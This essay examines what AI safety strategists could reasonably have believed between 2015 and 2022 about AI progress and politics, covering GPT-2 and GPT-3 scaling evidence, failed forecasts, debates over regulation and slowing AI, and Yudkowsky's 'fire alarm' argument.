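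The most useful evidence for forecasting AI was a comparison of four sizes of GPT-2. In one of the tests, the model had to predict the last word of a long passage, and in another it had to fill in a noun missing from a children's book.

| Parameters | Last word correct | Missing noun correct |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% |
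| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| People | over 95% | 96% |

Radford and colleagues emphasised that larger models did better across tasks, and that even the largest had not yet learned all it could from its data. The largest answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest. They had a plausible case that scaling up further would keep improving performance. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already made this case in a 2017 study of how the performance of several kinds of network improved with size and data.

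From the same table, a reader in 2019 could also reasonably have expected scaling, the practice of improving models with more computing power, data and parameters, to stall well short of human performance. On the last-word test, each doubling in size added about six percentage points between the two smallest models, four between the middle two and three between the two largest. On the missing-noun test, the largest model did no better than the one half its size.

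Some researchers also made broader arguments against scaling. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning needed far too much data, coped badly with unfamiliar situations and would have to be combined with other methods. In November 2019 François Chollet, a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. GPT-2 fitted both arguments well, since it was trained on eight million web pages and still could not reliably summarise an article.

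### The staged release

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model at first because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news articles, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. It released only the smallest version in February 2019, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it gave outside researchers early access to study the risks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the staged release was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

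OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and knew that other groups could reproduce the model. It also recommended that governments monitor how AI was spreading and measure how quickly its abilities were improving. A leading AI company was therefore making a specific policy request almost four years before ChatGPT.

Many researchers and journalists reacted badly to the release. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that it was extremely unpopular. Some critics called the announcement odd marketing for a trinket, others thought it broke academic norms, and others saw young people making claims about a world they didn't understand. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* treated OpenAI's advance briefing of selected journalists as normal, but mocked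 the resulting stories about an AI too dangerous to release, arguing that OpenAI had only improved a text generator. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had also released a language model in stages. Its head, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

Other readers were impressed. OpenAI had published a sample in which GPT-2 reported the discovery of talking unicorns. Within weeks of the release, the essay in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) had already pointed out hindsight bias about the model. It noted how easy it was to say in retrospect that more data and computation would of course produce better models, and argued that a colleague shown the unicorn story a day before the announcement would not have believed that a machine wrote it.

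The results of the experiment mostly favoured the critics. OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. People surveyed by a team at Cornell gave its output a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, but the next smaller model scored almost as high. Other groups had also released larger models. Someone who followed the episode closely could have concluded that warnings about language models were premature.

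Looking back, Clark writes that all the uses and misuses on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly much later and with far better systems, and that the harms have so far been less significant than he expected. He also suspects that the cautious release encouraged other groups to build copies to prove OpenAI wrong. By his rough estimate, GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 to train in 2019 and about $500 five years later, so holding it back could not have worked for long. Clark was writing as an executive of an AI company and used these lessons to argue against strict regulation, so his policy conclusions deserve some caution. But he is criticising his own judgement, and his account supports a modest defence of the people who waited, because even those with the best view of the technology in 2019 misjudged when its effects would arrive.

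OpenAI's staff had a better view than outsiders. Clark recalls that they had begun research on what became known as scaling laws in parallel with GPT-2, so they already had some idea of what its successors would be like. 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview with OpenAI's policy team, describes briefing officials on where the technology might go over the next four to five years. The officials found this helpful and rarely heard it from anyone else.

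Outsiders did not see the scaling research in full until 2020, but some strategists were close enough to ask about it. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. It is unclear how much he learned about this work in 2019, but a funder with a board seat could have found out more with reasonable effort than an independent researcher could.

### Forecasts that failed in the other direction

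A strategist in the 2010s saw AlexNet, AlphaGo, the transformer and GPT-2 alongside many other developments, including confident forecasts of change that did not come. We can pick out those four as steady progress toward ChatGPT only because we now know which results mattered.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had built AlexNet, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hinton was as well qualified as anyone to judge the technology. Software did become good at reading certain kinds of scan, but radiologists do much more than that, and hospitals were still hiring them five years later.

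Self-driving cars were a more public disappointment. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. In October 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. After AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017, VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* included "Self-driving cars? Check." in a list of AI's achievements, though it described general AI as far off. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, but by the end of 2022 such services had reached only a few places.

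These failures affect how much a reasonable person should have learned from the successes. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by

P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

Suppose someone in 2015 gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. They thought a feat as striking as AlphaGo was 90% likely by 2016 if transformative AI was coming that soon, and 60% likely if it wasn't, because AI often produces impressive demonstrations that lead nowhere. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so AlphaGo should raise their estimate from 10% to about 14%. If they had thought such a feat only 10% likely if transformative AI was further off, the ratio would be 9 and their estimate would rise to 50%.

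The numbers are invented, but they show how hindsight distorts the argument. A critic who remembers only the signals that came true will think false alarms were rare, and so overestimate how much each signal should have persuaded people. The unmet forecasts about radiology and driving were good evidence that false alarms were common. Defenders of restraint can make the opposite mistake if they list only the failures. Problems with cars and hospitals involved safety, regulation and the physical world, and had little bearing on whether a model could learn to write.

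People can interpret a result like AlphaGo's 2016 victory differently once they know what followed. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), who runs DeepMind, writes that the victory heralded the modern era of AI, and quotes Lee Sedol's view that AlphaGo had offered "a definitive preview of the AI era". Hassabis can point to later systems that used AlphaGo's methods, including one that proves mathematical theorems. But the models that changed politics in 2023 came mainly from predicting text and owed little to AlphaGo's combination of search and self-play. A strategist who concluded from AlphaGo in 2016 that AI was moving fast would have been right, but could easily have spent the next three years following the wrong line of research.

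### What changed between 2020 and 2022

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. If data and training time were not the limit, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

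L(N) = (c / N)^0.076,

where c is a constant. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, which is a 16% reduction. Similar rules held for data and for computation, where the pattern continued over more than seven orders of magnitude.

This was much better evidence than four versions of GPT-2. A developer could now estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it. The rule did not predict which abilities would come with a lower loss, and a sceptic could still argue that better text prediction would never amount to reasoning.

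OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later, on 28 May 2020. Its design was much the same as GPT-2's, but it had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. GPT-3 scored 76% on the last-word test, up from GPT-2's 63%. That was a gain of about two points for each doubling in size, so the sceptics who saw a slowdown in GPT-2's results had been right about that test. But GPT-3 could also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, and it scored 86% on the same test when given examples. It scored 30% on the factual questions with examples, while GPT-2 had scored 4.1%. People did hardly better than chance at telling its short news articles from human ones.

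The same month, Hernandez and Brown (2020) reported that training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Hardware improving at the traditional rate would have cut the cost of computation only elevenfold over those years. The two effects multiply, so the same result would be nearly 500 times cheaper. The limits on spending that Carey had emphasised in 2018 were therefore less of a barrier than they appeared.

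Some people changed their minds at this point. In the 2023 forum discussion about why the community had been unprepared, one participant recalled mostly ignoring transformers until GPT-3. They had believed that true AI would need a recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, and had not realised that a transformer does something similar when it adds each new word it writes to its input. They changed their mind after seeing transformers learn from a few examples and write passable computer code, both of which they had thought were far off. Although this is a recollection, it describes a reasonable theory that turned out to be wrong and that the participant dropped when the evidence arrived.

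Doubt was still possible in the summer of 2020. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much" and that it still made very silly mistakes. Karnofsky's doubts about its practical use in 2021 were also fair. But anyone arguing for waiting now had to explain why the improvement would stop. In 2016 they could simply say that nobody knew whether one method could produce many different skills, but after GPT-3 there was published evidence that it could, along with a formula for how prediction improves with size.

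Mathematics was one good candidate for a limit on deep-learning progress. In March 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, then mostly at Berkeley, published a test of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best model solved about 7%, and they calculated that enlarging models would be an impractical way to reach a high score. That August Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author and one of the friends who had advised Karnofsky in 2016, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score by the end of June 2022. Their median forecast was about 13%. Google's model Minerva, announced that month, scored 50%.

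This was a clear, dated test, unlike the milestone forecasts in the surveys of AI researchers, and it showed that well-informed people had underestimated progress. It was only one benchmark, but the forecasters had also been too cautious about a broad test of academic knowledge. In April 2022 Google had announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes, and OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into detailed pictures. By then, anyone still relying on a judgment made after AlphaGo was ignoring two years of published evidence.

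Hendrycks, who by then was running the Center for AI Safety, says he did change his plans. He recalls concluding in 2022, before ChatGPT, that public interest in AI was about to surge. One reason was that he expected scores on the academic-knowledge test, which he had also created, to rise enough in 2023 that Google would see AI as a threat to its search engine. Another was that wealthy and well-connected people he met at a party were becoming anxious about AI. He cut back his technical work and began writing introductions to AI risk for experts and the public.

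## What could strategists reasonably believe about politics?

When Dan Hendrycks changed his plans in 2022, he was forecasting people's reactions as well as AI's progress. Few strategists before him had expected a surge of public interest. Someone who thought AI might arrive within ten years had reason to campaign only if campaigning could reduce the danger, and many in the community doubted that it could. They thought nobody knew what to ask for, early laws would be bad, publicity would make enemies and speed up a race, and a small group might build the technology before any government noticed. Katja Grace, who had led the 2016 survey of researchers, disputed many of these reasons in December 2022, but most of the evidence for and against them had been available for years.

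### What Bostrom and Open Philanthropy wrote about government

In September 2014, soon after *Superintelligence* came out, Beckstead, Bostrom and five colleagues at Oxford and Cambridge asked for more government action on extreme risks from several new technologies. In their policy brief, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, they wrote that market and political circumstances had produced a "deficit of regulation", and they offered some first policy proposals.

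A year later the community's main funder, Open Philanthropy, was more cautious about AI. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) said that the risks and policy options were poorly understood and that "advocating for regulation would be premature." Open Philanthropy also worried that funding the field might lead to bad regulation, but guessed that it would make bad regulation less likely. It reasoned that more thought about policy should lead governments to regulate only when they needed to, and that people would see less need for rules if computer scientists were visibly working on the risks.

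Karnofsky, the foundation's head, expanded on this in a May 2016 post with the same main title, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that regulating AI at that point would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it could slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. But he also thought governments might intervene too early whatever the community did, so he was interested in funding institutions that could say credibly whether and when to regulate, even if their answer for the foreseeable future was "don't". CSET, a think tank Jason Matheny later founded with Open Philanthropy as its main funder, fits that description well.

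Karnofsky also expected that if transformative AI came very close, many people would be "intensely aware" of its benefits and risks and would work to manage them. He gave no detailed argument for this, though it was important for deciding when to campaign. If people were going to become aware anyway, an early campaign would add less, and preparing for that moment would be worth more.

None of these people thought government was irrelevant. In slides from January 2017, Bostrom (2017) listed solving intelligence, scalable control and "the AI governance problem" as the things to do for a good outcome. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, treated the reactions of influential actors as one of two main sources of risk, along with AI that does not reliably do what people want.

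### Nobody knew what to ask for

In 2015 it was fair to call the policy options poorly understood. When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited proposals for AI policy centres that year, it asked applicants to work out which policies were worth studying and how to judge them by criteria such as whether they could be enforced or compliance verified. FLI then recommended $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Bostrom. The centre would develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact, according to *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016).

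The early results were abstract. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2018, first drafted in 2016) derives a set of "desiderata", considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. These could help someone compare two bills, but they included nothing a legislator could vote on. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann 2017) reports on an August 2017 workshop in San Francisco on timelines and policy, attended by staff from MIRI, FHI, FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. So a few people were looking for policies to propose, though not for long.

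The pessimists had a serious argument that the search would fail. To prevent a catastrophe, a law would have to stop every project that might cause one, including those in other countries. Legislators would need to define the forbidden research, and companies would look for ways around the definition. Governments that expected a military advantage would suspect each other of cheating, and checking a rival's software would require very intrusive inspections.

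The history of arms control gave this argument partial support. The first treaty to limit nuclear testing came in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima, and it covered only tests that other countries could detect from outside. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Agreements to limit missiles worked better, because satellites could count silos and, later, inspectors could visit them.

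Whether AI was more like missiles or germs depended on how people would build it. Code is easy to hide, but by 2018 OpenAI's figures on computing power showed that the leading systems needed large numbers of specialised chips. A government could track those chips, which suggested at least one line of policy. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its motive was mainly military rivalry, but a participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* who worked in Washington saw the controls as a step towards overseeing AI production.

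Nobody in 2016 had a law to propose that would reliably prevent a catastrophe, so strategists had good reason to doubt that they could ask for one. That doubt was weaker for smaller measures, which were easier to think of. These included public money for safety research, which MIRI had itself asked for, and a government office to track AI's abilities. The community was also partly responsible for the lack of proposals, because it had put few people to work on them.

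### Early rules might be the wrong rules

The worry about premature regulation has a respectable history outside AI. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to control.

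The best-known precedent is the meeting on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Biologists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared creating a dangerous microbe. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people then met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the risk, while deferring the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared.

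Asilomar is evidence against the belief that early rules stay fixed. It also shows that scientists could get precautions adopted before anyone was hurt. Strategists knew the case well, since MIRI published a study of it by Grace in 2015 and FLI chose the same site for its 2017 conference.

But the biologists had advantages that the AI safety community lacked. They ran the experiments themselves, they could say exactly which ones to suspend, and most of them depended on public grants, so the funding agency could enforce its guidelines without a new law. In 2016 companies did much of the leading AI research with their own money, and nobody could name an experiment that was too dangerous to run. Asilomar was also a meeting of experts rather than a mass campaign, so as a precedent it supports FLI's approach of persuading researchers first at least as well as it supports lobbying.

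Later evidence gave the worry more support. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, even though GPT-3 was almost a year old. A law from 2016 would probably have missed language models too. Yet the Commission wrote its draft without waiting for the safety community to feel ready, and negotiators still had time to add the missing rules. Open Philanthropy's staff had already written in 2015 that governments might eventually regulate AI whatever funders did, and that more attention could make the rules better. Taken together, this is a reason to avoid pushing for a hasty law, but also to take part once somebody else has started writing one.

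### Publicity might make enemies

Karnofsky thought it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this field. He believed that attempts to raise the profile of AI risk had already led to exaggerated media coverage, and that AI researchers might become hostile to discussing the subject at all if they came to see it as a threat to their work. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of GoodAI also warned against fearmongering that could lead to overregulation, though their company was trying to build general AI and so had an obvious interest in saying this.

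Karnofsky tested part of this belief. In early 2016 his team asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, although few had thought about the subject for long. A few prominent researchers who may have been highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations suggest that researchers would tolerate discussion of risk, but they don't show how researchers would have reacted to a campaign for laws restricting them.

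Political advocacy also risked making AI safety a partisan issue, and climate change was the obvious precedent. In the late 1990s, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that global warming had already begun. A decade later, the two groups were more than 30 percentage points apart. A cause that one party adopts can lose the other party's support for a generation, and the AI safety community would have needed support from both.

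Some evidence suggested that AI had not reached that point. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 for the governance programme at Oxford, and 82% agreed that robots and AI needed careful management. But people could agree without giving anything up, and few voters would have ranked AI near the economy or health care in importance. An early campaigner might have found wide but shallow sympathy, which is useful for passing a modest measure quietly and much less useful for winning a fight with an industry.

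Someone who worked at FHI recalls a discussion there in about 2019 of the growing hostility between researchers on "AI ethics", who study present harms such as biased software, and those on "AI safety". The dispute had little to do with political parties, but the people in the discussion expected it to get much worse when worries about AI became mainstream. They had specific ideas for preventing this, such as helping each side attend the other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out. By this account, FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved their own organisation and got about a fifth of one junior person's working week. Although the recollection dates from 2023, it fits FHI's small staff and its trouble with hiring.

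Many members also disliked advocacy in itself. MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, thought that solving the problem required an environment where people could think clearly, and that politics made this harder. As late as mid-2022, when some members ran a contest for short, persuasive statements of AI risk, it caused controversy on LessWrong because it looked too much like political advocacy.

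### Publicity might speed up the race

Warning people that AI could become immensely powerful also gives them a reason to build it. The worst example of this is the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The United States then built its own and, as Beckstead and colleagues pointed out, bombed Hiroshima only six years after the letter.

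Bostrom's central concern in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) was that sharing research openly could worsen a "racing dynamic", in which competitors accept a higher risk of catastrophe to finish first. He was writing about openness, but a publicity campaign could have a similar effect if it convinced more governments that advanced AI was worth racing to build.

Events in 2016 and 2017 gave strategists good reason to take this seriously, because governments that noticed AI tended to want more of it. Within days of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, the South Korean government announced a fund of about $860 million for AI research. In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

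The same events also weakened the case for staying quiet. By the end of 2017 the great powers were interested in AI, and a few nonprofits could no longer prevent that by staying silent. Governments can also influence some of the things that lead developers to cut corners in a race, such as how much developers trust each other, how much they would share the gains from cooperating, and how much a developer would lose by being careful while others were not.

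Quiet contact with wealthy technologists also risked encouraging a race. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for safety research in 2015 and helped found OpenAI later that year, partly because he was worried about the risks. OpenAI then did more than any other company to accelerate the field. The community's private warnings had therefore helped create a new competitor, and a strategist who feared a race had as much reason to worry about private persuasion as about public campaigning.

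### A small group might get there first

The strongest reason to think politics was pointless came from an older picture of how AI would arrive. A participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion recalled that in the early 2000s the usual scenario was "some bright guy building AI in his basement", because people thought insight mattered far more than resources. If such a program could improve itself to superhuman levels within days, there would be no industry to regulate and no time to pass a law. The only useful preparation would be to solve the technical problem first.

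This reasoning is valid if the picture is right, but people at the time disagreed about whether it was. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff was likely enough to plan for. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, published a detailed case for a slower one. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, which would give governments several years of obvious upheaval to act. Most of the researchers who answered the first two surveys also thought a very fast takeoff unlikely.

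By then it had become implausible that a lone genius would build advanced AI in a basement. AlphaGo ran on hundreds of graphics chips, and MIRI's strategy of April 2017 assumed that a handful of well-funded laboratories would matter most. A fast takeoff could still happen inside one of those laboratories, but the law can reach a laboratory through its premises, investors, employees and electricity supply. Someone who still dismissed regulation in 2018 because a lone genius might evade it was relying on an outdated assumption.

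It's hard to know how many people did. One participant in the discussion thought that most people worried about AI had once expected a fast takeoff, that this was less clear in recent years, and that this expectation had not been the central reason for neglecting outreach.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), made the most influential argument about how people would react as AI approached. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Each person looks calm while checking how the others are reacting,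 so everyone sees a room full of calm people.

Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm's main use is social. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, which is usually false. But when the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and people can leave without looking foolish. He argued that AGI would have no such alarm, for several reasons:

- **Even leading experts get little notice.** Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.
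- **Most experts know less than the leaders.** The people closest to success determine when a breakthrough comes, so the average researcher's sense that the problem is still very hard says little about the date.
- **Researchers judge by today's tools.** They find their current work difficult and forget that better software will make it easy in a few years.
- **Every sign is open to dispute.** When a machine does something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as many did after Deep Blue won at chess.

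He had also run a small test at a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The second forecast only just held. GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, and another language model scored nearly 90% that summer.

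Yudkowsky wanted people to stop waiting and start technical safety work. He suggested that anyone who felt too uncertain to act should imagine that everybody else shared their forecast and thought it right to respond. If acting then seemed easy, the real obstacle was fear of embarrassment. The essay wasn't about lobbying, but it had two conflicting implications for politics. It gave reason to doubt Karnofsky's hope that people would become aware in time, and therefore to start persuading them early. But it also suggested that persuasion would fail, because Yudkowsky proposed a "law of continued failure", under which institutions that ignore a clear long-term threat will also mishandle the next warning. Pessimists later cited the pandemic as an example, because governments kept allowing research that makes viruses more dangerous.

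The events of 2023 refuted part of this. ChatGPT worked much like the alarm that Yudkowsky had described. Millions of people tried it and knew that others had too. Within months the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public statement about extinction risk, and worrying about AI became respectable. His narrower prediction has held up better, since experts still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. He had also allowed that a general panic might come by coincidence and for bad reasons, which makes the essay hard to refute outright.

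A careful reader in 2017 could have found weaknesses in Yudkowsky's argument without knowing any of this. An experiment with students in a waiting room is weak evidence about governments. In his two main historical cases, flight and nuclear fission, almost nobody was trying to warn the public beforehand. Asilomar was a counterexample, and the ozone layer was a better one. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that gases from spray cans were destroying it, and the United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Yudkowsky himself mentioned in the essay that Bostrom's book and a tweet from Musk had suddenly made AI risk easier to discuss. The fair conclusion in 2017 was that an alarm might or might not come, and that nobody should count on either.

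### How fast opinion moved

Several people have since said that the speed of the change surprised them more than the change itself. The researcher who wished in 2023 that the community had prepared more "huge asks" was apparently Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind. For at least a couple of years, he had expected the subject to become mainstream and the quality of debate then to fall. He saw no good way to improve public debate himself, so he planned to advise people who made important decisions, which was a major reason he joined an AI company. He thinks that plan worked fairly well, but he says he was wrong to expect opinion to shift gradually.

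Another participant defended that assumption by pointing out that for 15 years voters had cared vastly more about other subjects, with no sign of a sudden change. That describes the polls reasonably well, but political scientists had long known that such calm can be misleading. In 1984 John Kingdon argued, from hundreds of interviews with people in and around the US government, that chances to pass major policy open suddenly, often after a crisis, and soon close, and that they benefit advocates who already have a proposal worked out. Kingdon's book was a standard text, and Karnofsky himself had written in 2016 that his foundation approached immigration and economic policy by patiently laying groundwork for an uncertain future. Nobody could have used Kingdon's book to predict ChatGPT, but people who study political shifts had given little support for expecting a slow, steady one.

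In a forum discussion in late 2023, an OpenAI employee wrote that people with the gloomiest views had been far too pessimistic about government, and that he and others had told them so before ChatGPT. He also thought that people generally take AI risk seriously only once they take AGI seriously, which would mean that the new interest in regulation could not have been achieved earlier. One of the pessimists replied that the criticism was right about their views from roughly 2018 to 2021. They had known of no policies that seemed likely to help, and had distrusted colleagues who sought influential jobs without any idea of what they would do with the power. They still stood by that objection, but they regretted believing that no development would ever alarm enough people to change the politics. They resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works when he had not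 backed it with a clear model.

This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how common such deference was. But better forecasting of AI would not have fixed the problem it describes. The claim that governments would never take AI risk seriously was about politics, and the people who accepted it from Yudkowsky were relying on someone whose expertise was in another field. They could have checked it against the history of ozone, recombinant DNA and arms control, or asked people who had worked in a legislature.

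## Which choices were mistakes on the evidence of the time?

Some of the community's pessimism about politics was well supported, and some came from people with no special knowledge of government. Its four forms of restraint therefore need to be judged separately: no mass campaign, no lobbying for binding law, no attempt to slow AI down, and little preparation for a change in the political mood. Each was a mistake only if it rested on a careless forecast or did not follow from the forecast.

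### Two hard problems, two standards

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) makes the criticism that depends least on hindsight. It appeared three weeks after ChatGPT, but Grace had been arguing the point with colleagues for months. In her corner of the community, people had spent about fifteen years trying to work out how to build a safe superhuman AI before anyone built a dangerous one. They took the enormous difficulty of this as a reason to work very hard on it. When someone suggested preventing the dangerous AI instead, they objected that too many people would have to cooperate. Grace thought it far from obvious which task was harder. She wrote that if people had reacted the same way to obstacles in technical research, Yudkowsky would have given up in 2005.

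Her main complaint was that people dismissed the subject without studying it. She had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, though she tentatively guessed that it was. She used "slowing" broadly, to include less money for AI in general, a shift from riskier to safer research, or a halt to one kind of work until researchers could show it was safe. Most of the methods she listed were undramatic, such as persuading funders, agreeing in advance when laboratories should pause, or regulating the trade in chips. She suspected that people who heard "slow down AI" pictured sabotage or an impossible world treaty and did not consider the idea further.

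One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that several of these measures were already under way, so the neglect was less complete than Grace had suggested. She had allowed for this, saying that she saw only part of a large community.

She offered counterexamples to the common assumption that nobody can hold back a valuable technology for long, and anyone could have looked them up in 2014. Countries with very different cultures barely pursue human cloning, although no treaty binds them all. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples show that it wasn't safe to assume slowing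 AI would fail, but they don't show that it would have worked, because few of them offered governments as much military or commercial advantage as AI.

Grace also answered the argument that a law is useless unless it stops every dangerous project. She described a habit of treating any force as either zero or unlimited, so that a temporary delay counts as no delay at all. A law that delayed such projects by a year would give safety researchers another year to work and politicians another year to change their minds. Pessimists who rejected regulation because some project would escape it were making a logical error they could have noticed in 2016.

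Rohin Shah, the DeepMind safety researcher, objected that a slowdown could make a later takeover by AI easier, because computers and methods would keep improving in the meantime. He also thought restrictions would probably fall hardest on the most careful companies. These are serious objections to particular policies, and weighing them requires analysing those policies.

The fear of losing a race was another common reason for dismissing a slowdown, and Grace examined it with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If that were all, each player should build whatever the other does. But suppose there is also a probability d that building destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. The expected payoff to a player is then:

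| | The other builds | The other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10d | 9 − 20d |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Grace worked through the case where d is 50%. A player should then build if the rival builds, because −6 is better than −10, and hold back if the rival holds back, because 0 is better than −1. With these payoffs, building is always best when d is below 45%, and holding back is always best when d is above 90%. Between those values, each player does best by copying the other, so talking to the rival becomes valuable.

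The game's payoffs and thresholds are invented, but it shows an inconsistency. Someone who thought that misaligned AI would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky did by 2022, had no reason to fear that a rival would win the race, since nobody would win it. Someone who put the risk at 10% could cite that fear more consistently.

Even then the answer is uncertain. Grace built a more detailed model in which unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into speed but gets half the benefit of any safety work the cautious side does. The cautious side should still go as slowly as possible, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than its own chance of winning. Grace thinks her models are probably not very good and claims only that the right choice isn't obvious. Researchers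 at FHI had published a mathematical model of an AI race in 2013, so the community had people who could have done this analysis much earlier.

The one good reason to demand more of a campaign than of a research programme is that a failed campaign can make the next one harder, while a failed proof harms almost nobody. Strategists could therefore prefer research even if they thought the two problems were equally difficult. This risk justifies caution about launching a campaign but not about studying one, which takes few resources and offends nobody.

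### Who objected before the outcome was known?

In late 2023, Richard Ngo, an OpenAI employee who had earlier worked at DeepMind, complained that the gloomiest people had been far too pessimistic about government. He wrote that he and others had predicted this error, and he mentioned discussions with Yudkowsky. If so, the pessimists had heard the opposing case and could have checked it.

Two things support his recollection. One of the pessimists admitted that between 2018 and 2021 they had held roughly the view Ngo described, though they thought it too early to say how much pessimism had been warranted. In late 2021, MIRI also published transcripts of long debates between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which touched on how governments would respond to AI. But this evidence mostly concerns the last few years before ChatGPT, and it doesn't show that anyone had made a good case against the pessimists in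 2015.

Somebody did make such a case in 2015, and it was Sam Altman. He was then president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported in the first week of March that he wanted the US and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Altman's post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, proposed a new agency and several specific rules:

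- AI companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how they worked.
- Beyond a certain level of ability, development would happen only on computers cut off from any network.
- A person would have to approve each step when software improved itself.
- Outsiders would review parts of the code.
- Groups that complied would get generous research funding, especially for safety.

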